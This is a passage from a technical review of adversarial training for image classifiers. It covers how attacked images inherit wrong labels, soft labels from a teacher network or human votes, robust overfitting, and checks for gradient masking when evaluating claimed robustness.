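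In their simplest example, everyone agrees on the clean images, but after the attack the true probability of the original label is only 90%. Labels drawn from the true probabilities would differ from the original for about one image in ten. Adversarial training keeps the original label for every attacked image, so about 10% of its labels are wrong, even though each image has changed only slightly.

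They also prove a lower limit on the share of wrong labels. Its main term is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma}{L},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget, $q$ is the average probability of the stored label on clean images, and $\sigma$ and $L$ describe how sharply the true probabilities curve and change around an image. The mismatch should therefore grow with the budget and with the ambiguity of the dataset. Nobody knows $\sigma$ or $L$ for photographs, so the formula can't give a number for CIFAR-10. The proof also assumes that the probability of the correct label curves upward in every direction, which can't be true where it has already reached 100%.

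The mismatch might explain robust overfitting. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images usually rises for a while and then falls, even though the network keeps improving on its training images. Dong and colleagues reproduced this by attacking 5,000 training images once, then training normally on the fixed results. Random noise didn't cause overfitting, even when it was strong enough to make the test about as hard. This fits their explanation, since noise doesn't push a picture of a horse towards a dog. But attacks differ from noise in other ways, and nobody asked people what they saw in the attacked images.

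*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives separate evidence that wrong labels do this kind of damage. The more wrong labels a network memorised, the more errors it made under PGD attack, while its errors on clean images grew much more slowly.

### Soft targets from a model

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to train a first network adversarially and use its probabilities as labels for a second. If $q_T(z)$ stands for the first network's probabilities for the attacked image $z$, after dividing its raw scores by $T$, and $e_y$ for the inherited label with 100% probability, the new label is

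$$\lambda\, q_T(z) + (1-\lambda)\, e_y.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, if the first network gives an attacked image of a horse 60% "horse" and 40% "dog", the image's label becomes 68% "horse" and 32% "dog". A search on attacked validation images sets $T$ and $\lambda$. Those images presumably have inherited labels as well, so the mismatch still partly affects the search.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at the best point in training and at the end.

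| Labels for attacked training images | Best point | End of training | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Soft, with fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| Soft, with tuned settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |

The tuned soft labels almost eliminate robust overfitting, including on CIFAR-100. Stopping training at the best point gives much of the same benefit, and the soft labels add 1.7 points of robust accuracy over that.

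Soft labels alone don't seem to be enough to make a network resist attacks. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) discusses a method that trains on attacked images whose labels give every class the same probability. The method hardly improved accuracy under attack, because the labels contained no information about what the picture showed.

These results don't confirm the claim about human votes, since the labels came from a network. CIFAR-10H would only partly fix the mismatch because its votes are for clean images. In the example where an attack shifts opinion about a horse from 90–10 to 55–40, the old votes are 35 points from the new opinion, which is only slightly better than the inherited hard label's 45. Collecting fresh votes is impractical for adversarial training because it makes new attacked images in every pass through the data. With 50,000 images and 100 passes,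 even one vote per attacked image would require five million answers, and training would have to wait for them.

### The missing test

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on human soft labels and then tested it with a strong attack. *Soften to Defend* (2024) combines adversarial training with softened labels and tests with AutoAttack, but its labels come from the network's own predictions. Recent work with human votes has measured things other than resistance to strong attacks.

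In *Same Target, Different Basins*, training on annotators' votes instead of majority labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.0 to 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10H, with slightly higher accuracy. The study also tested how well the networks recognised pictures from other datasets as unfamiliar, but it didn't test the networks against adversarial attacks. Singh and colleagues list "improved robustness" among their findings, but they mean that a classifier can train for longer before it overfits. Pavlovic and colleagues tested accuracy, calibration and training stability. They also write that human soft labels improve robustness, but for this they cite experiments by Peterson and colleagues and by Collins and colleagues.

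### What to check

The questions below apply to any claim that soft labels make a classifier robust.

| Question | Peterson and colleagues | Collins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did they report accuracy under attack, or only a loss? | both | only a loss |
| What was the strongest attack? | PGD, which left 1% accuracy | FGSM |
| Did the networks have adversarial training? | no | no |
| Was there a control with soft labels that contain no human information? | not under attack | yes, and it gave most of the improvement |
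| What was the reference? | stored labels | human answers about clean images |
| Are there margins of error? | not for the attacks | yes, and many overlap |

The attack used to test a model needs the closest check, because the claimed gains are small. In the supplementary results of Reznik and colleagues, eleven robust ImageNet classifiers were 2.3 to 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. Each of these drops is larger than the 1.7 points that Dong and colleagues gained. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two training set-ups looked more robust under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

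AutoAttack can also be too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence that kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 because one of its components produced misleading gradients. Adversarial images made against a copy without that component cut the full defence's accuracy to roughly 20–30%.

Soft labels change the loss that many attacks follow, which can make an attack fail even though the model is still vulnerable. A paper should rule out this problem, known as gradient masking. Adding steps to an attack should eventually stop lowering accuracy. In *MemLoss* (2025), accuracy went from 52.23% after 40 steps to 52.10% after 500, and was still 52.10% after 1,000. An attack that can change the image without limit should bring accuracy to zero, since it can replace the whole picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found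 a network that kept 16% accuracy under such an attack, a sign that the attack had failed. An attack that does better without access to the gradients than with it also suggests masking. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) detected masking in two earlier defences this way.

If a gain remains after these checks, the next step is to test whether it came from human disagreement. New votes also correct some wrong labels, so one control should train on the most common human answer alone. When Pavlovic and colleagues did this for disputed MNIST digits, corrected labels accounted for about a third of the improvement in how well one network matched people's answers. Another control should keep each image's most common answer but take the split of the remaining votes from a different image with the same most common answer. If robust accuracy is just as high with the swapped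 votes, the gain didn't require information about which images people disagree on.
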